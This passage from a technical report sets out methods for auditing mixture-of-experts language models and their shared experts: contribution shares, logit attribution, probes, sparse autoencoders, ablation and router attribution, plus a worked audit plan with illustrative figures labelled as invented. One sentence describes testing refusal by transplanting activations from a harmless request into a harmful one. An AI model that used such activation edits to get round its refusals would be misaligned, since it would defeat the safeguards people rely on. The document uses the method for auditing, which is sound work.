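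Calculating contribution shares takes little compute, but storing the full output vectors takes a lot of space. For each token at one DeepSeekMoE 16B layer, the combined shared output and six routed outputs make seven vectors of 2,048 coordinates. At two bytes per coordinate, a million tokens take up about 29 gigabytes per layer. The auditor can avoid most of this storage by calculating the shares during the run and saving only those. Activations are harder to access in the largest models. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, is devoted to collecting them from a model with a trillion parameters.

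### From the layer's output to the answer

Even a part that supplies most of a layer's output may not affect the answer. If the model in the example above chooses between two answers by the second coordinate alone, the shared output $(3,0)$ contributes nothing to the choice, while the routed output $(-1,2)$ contributes 2. Later layers may also cancel what a part adds or be unaffected by it.

Direct logit attribution measures the direct effect of a component's output on the model's score for a token. It takes the dot product of that output with the token's scoring vector and omits effects through later layers, as does Ying and colleagues' score for single hidden units. The model normalises the combined vector before scoring it, so Herbst and colleagues approximate that step as linear around its actual input, which lets them add up the effects of separate components. Their equations don't include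 shared experts, but the same calculation works for a shared expert's output.

Herbst and colleagues used direct effects to test descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. They wrote prompts in which an expert should promote a particular word, and in most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. The test is weak because OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token, so almost any expert the router selected could qualify. They also calculated the effects without removing any expert. They consider comparisons with the output vocabulary unreliable in early layers.

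They also rank passages to find those that show what an expert does. An expert may run and add almost nothing, so the ranking uses the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model wrote descriptions from the top passages, and these scored an F1 above 0.8 for most experts. In the RouterInterp study, descriptions based on a similar ranking scored only 0.31 on OLMoE. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests, because half of the examples in the newer test were positive. Always answering yes would score 0.67 there, compared with 0.26 in the RouterInterp test. Neither score measures what a shared expert does, but the ranking would work for one with its gate weight set to 1.

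### Probes on the shared experts

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains to recover a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Probing the shared experts' output shows whether the property is easy to read there. But the shared experts may have just passed it on from their input, so the auditor should train the same kind of probe on the vector entering the layer. The comparison suggests that the shared experts made the property easier to read only if the probe is more accurate on their output than on that vector.

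Comparisons between shared and routed experts need further precautions. Herbst and colleagues trained probes on hidden units for 58 concepts and reported each model's best result from any layer or expert. Probes on single units did better in MoE models than in dense ones. However, counting only the best result favours the MoE model for two reasons. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while a dense model has only one feed-forward network per layer. An average OLMoE expert also receives only about 625 of the 5,000 tokens per concept, so its scores vary more by chance.

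The same bias would arise if an auditor compared two shared experts with the best of 64 routed ones. The auditor should pick the routed expert using one part of the data, then score it and the shared experts on another part.

Successful probes often detect information that the model barely uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a model judged whether statements were true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped 13 to 27 per cent of its answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

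Deleting the direction that a probe uses doesn't reliably test whether the model needs the information, because the information may remain readable in other directions (*Refit the Probe*, 2026). If the model's answer doesn't change after the deletion, the auditor should train a new probe on what is left before concluding that the model doesn't need the information.

### Learned features and shared experts

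Probes can find only properties that the auditor thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders find features without a prepared list, and they can attribute each feature to the experts that produced it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The strength of an active feature is a linear function of the layer's output plus a constant. That model has no shared experts, but adding them requires only one more term:

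$$f_k=a_k\cdot y_{\text{sh}}+\sum_i g_i\,a_k\cdot\mathrm{FFN}_i(u)+b_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the vector that detects feature $k$, $b_k$ is its constant, and $y_{\text{sh}}$ is the shared experts' output. An auditor could calculate from this how much of each feature comes from the shared experts.

Zhuo and colleagues found that a few experts produce most of each feature. In layer 30, the largest contribution averaged 51.2 per cent of the total positive contribution, while the highest gate weight averaged only 23.1 per cent. Some of this gap arises from picking the largest of eight numbers, but if eight experts divided a feature at random, the largest part would average 34 per cent, well below the observed figure.

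In this study, an expert was dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20 per cent of it on average. About 62 per cent of the features in layer 30 had one dominant expert, and 14 per cent had none. Expert 50 dominated features related to Java, and expert 57 dominated features related to front-end web code. This is evidence that some small experts can be described individually. But about half of the features an average expert dominated had another dominant expert. The model also had no shared experts, so the study can't show how much of each feature they would have supplied.

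The method takes a lot of compute, since each autoencoder had about a million features and the statistics came from 1.5 billion tokens. The decomposition is exact for a given feature, but the autoencoder only approximates the layer, and its features may not be ones the model uses.

Several projects have applied such methods to models with shared experts, but none provides a separate autoencoder for the shared output. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes autoencoders for all 40 layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Their input is the token's full vector, which combines the shared and routed outputs with everything from earlier layers. An auditor could still use them to analyse the shared output by taking its dot product with each feature's detection vector, at least if the full vector enters the autoencoder without further normalisation.

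Goodfire published autoencoders for DeepSeek-R1 in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Goodfire's model card, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, lists one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. The phrase "shared features" in this literature can mislead. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati's *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses it for features common to an MoE model and a dense one, which is unrelated to shared experts.

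Shabalin and Piotrowski measure the shared expert separately in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each of its 30 layers has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, eight of which run per token. For 23 short prompts, they estimated how much each hidden unit influenced the answer and added up the estimates for each expert. In most layers, the routed experts together had at most about half of the influence. In the last five layers, no hidden unit in a routed expert had enough influence to remain in the analysis. They warn that their method may be at fault, or that routed experts may matter less in some layers. This preliminary result suggests that a routing record could miss most of what influences the answer in many of this model's layers.

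Another option is a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one on a layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but only 25.6 per cent of the layer's hidden units had a closely matching feature. They did not report a separate figure for the shared expert. It has only 512 of the layer's 131,584 hidden units, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how well those units were matched.

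Reading the hidden units directly may take less compute and sometimes be more accurate. In Gemma 3 4B, a dense model, the most active units with a small trained correction reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the layer's output less well. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows how to treat an MoE layer as one wide network by multiplying each unit's activation by its expert's gate weight. A DeepSeekMoE shared expert fits into the same network with a weight of 1, so an auditor can list its most active units alongside those of the routed experts.

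### Replacing the experts' output

To find out whether a model needs its shared experts, the auditor has to change their output, and the result depends on what replaces it. Zero replacement sets the output to zero. Mean replacement uses the output averaged over many tokens, which keeps any constant part and removes what is specific to the token. Resampled replacement uses the output from a random other token, so the later layers receive a realistic vector with the wrong content.

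The shared output's mean $\mu$ and its variance $V$, the average squared distance from the mean, determine the size of each disturbance. For example, if the shared output is $(3,1)$ for half of the tokens and $(3,-1)$ for the other half, then $\mu=(3,0)$ and $V=1$.

| Replacement | Average squared change | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $V+\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ | 10 |
| Mean | $V$ | 1 |
| Resampled | $2V$ | 2 |

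Zero replacement may greatly exaggerate the importance of a shared expert with a large constant output. For example, some of the harm from switching off DeepSeekMoE 2B's shared expert may come from losing a constant that one stored vector could restore. Mean replacement would show how much. Its weakness is that the average of several normal outputs may be a vector the model never produces. If all three methods give similar results, the auditor can be more confident in the conclusion.

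For routed experts, the auditor should average or sample an expert's outputs only over tokens on which it ran, and keep the gate weights that the model's rule sets. Resampling can also test specific behaviors such as refusal. The auditor can take the shared expert's output from a harmless request, insert it at the corresponding token of a similar harmful request, and see whether the model now complies.

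A fair comparison removes the shared experts alone, then routed experts of the same total width alone, then both. If removing both does more harm than the two separate removals combined, each part was probably compensating for the other. If it does less, the model may have needed both parts at once, as in the fact-recall tests on Qwen1.5-MoE. Removing experts of equal width can still change the layer's output by different amounts, so the auditor should report how far each removal moved it. *Refit the Probe* uses random deletions of the same size as a control, since deleting enough random directions will eventually damage any model.

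### Tracing the shared output into later routers

Li, Zhang and colleagues provide a way to measure how much a shared expert's output affects later routing. A router's score is a dot product, so it splits into sub-scores from the original token, each attention layer and each earlier MoE layer. The normalisation before the router again prevents an exact split, so they hold its scaling factor $r$ at the value from the actual run. The shared output's sub-score for expert $n$ in a later layer is then

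$$s_n^{\text{sh}}=e_n\cdot\frac{\gamma\odot y_{\text{sh}}}{r}$$

where $e_n$ is the later router's vector for that expert, $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

The variance of a part's sub-scores across experts measures that part's influence on routing. Equal sub-scores have no variance and leave the selection unchanged, while sub-scores of 1, 0 and −1 have a variance of 2/3 and favour the first expert. Two parts can both have high variance and still cancel each other out, so it helps to calculate contribution shares for the scores as well, after subtracting the average over experts.

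Li, Zhang and colleagues found that in four models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MoE layers usually influenced later routing more than attention did, except in the first few layers. They did not isolate the shared experts, so it is unknown how much of the influence in DeepSeek-V2-Lite comes from those experts. Separating the influence of shared and routed experts would take one extra dot product for each expert in a later layer.

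The variance measure was tested on OLMoE by deleting the sub-scores of each expert in one early layer and counting how many places the selected experts moved in later rankings. The rank correlation between variance and movement was 0.60, 0.71 and 0.58 in the three later layers. Variance is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to this movement, and the auditor should repeat the deletion test for the shared output.

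An expert can be important even if it has little influence on routing. One of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two super experts ranked only 55th in its layer for influence on the next router, although removing the pair clearly harms the model. A shared expert could likewise have a large effect on the answer that never appears in a later routing record.

### An audit plan for one DeepSeekMoE 16B layer

Suppose an auditor finds that experts 12 and 40 in layer 14 of DeepSeekMoE 16B run unusually often on legal text, and wants to know whether they do the processing specific to legal text. The auditor collects court opinions and, for comparison, medical case reports of similar length and style. About a million tokens of each should be enough. If the layer selected experts at random with equal loads, the two would run together on about 7,400 tokens per million.

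In the configuration, the two shared experts have the same total width as experts 12 and 40, so the later removals are easy to compare. The auditor uses the logs to calculate the load and gate mass of both routed experts on each kind of text, then compares their co-selection with a shuffled baseline.

During the same run, the auditor records contribution shares for the shared experts, the pair, and the other routed experts, with and without their average outputs. The auditor also measures direct effects on legal terms to see whether any of these groups promotes them immediately. A probe for legal text would add little here, because the routing difference already shows that the vector entering the layer distinguishes the two kinds of text.

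The auditor intervenes only on tokens for which experts 12 and 40 both run. In separate runs, the auditor replaces the output of the shared experts, the pair, the shared experts and the pair together, and a control pair. The control pair is the two of the other four active experts whose combined gate weight is closest to that of experts 12 and 40. With three replacement methods, this requires 12 altered runs and one normal run. The table gives invented results for mean replacement.

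| Output replaced | Rise in loss, legal text | Rise in loss, medical text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared experts | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Experts 12 and 40 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Shared experts and experts 12 and 40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Control pair | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

These results would mean that the shared experts matter more to the model overall, but that experts 12 and 40 have the larger effect specific to legal text. Removing both groups together has a legal-specific effect of 0.15, about twice the sum of their separate effects. So the shared experts seem to do some of the same legal processing when the pair is missing, and an audit that removed only the pair would underestimate that processing. The auditor would still need to check that the differences exceed the variation between documents and hold for the other replacement methods.

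Finally, the auditor calculates the shared output's sub-scores in layers 15 to 27. If these sub-scores favour particular experts on legal text, and deleting them changes which experts are selected, the later routing records contain some evidence about the shared experts in layer 14.

| Access | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The shared experts do a quarter of this layer's expert computation. | Any claim about legal text |
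| Logs | The router sends legal text to experts 12 and 40 unusually often, and selects them together more often than chance. | These experts process legal content. |
| Activations | The shared experts supply a measured share of the output on legal text, with a measured direct effect on the scores. | The model needs that output. |
| Interventions | Replacing experts 12 and 40 in this layer harms predictions on these legal texts more than on the medical ones. | These experts do all of the model's legal processing. |

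A regulator who receives only RouteScan's thread counts has less information than the logs in this table provide. The counts can show that a prompt uses expert 12 or expert 40 unusually often, but not whether both experts ran on the same token.
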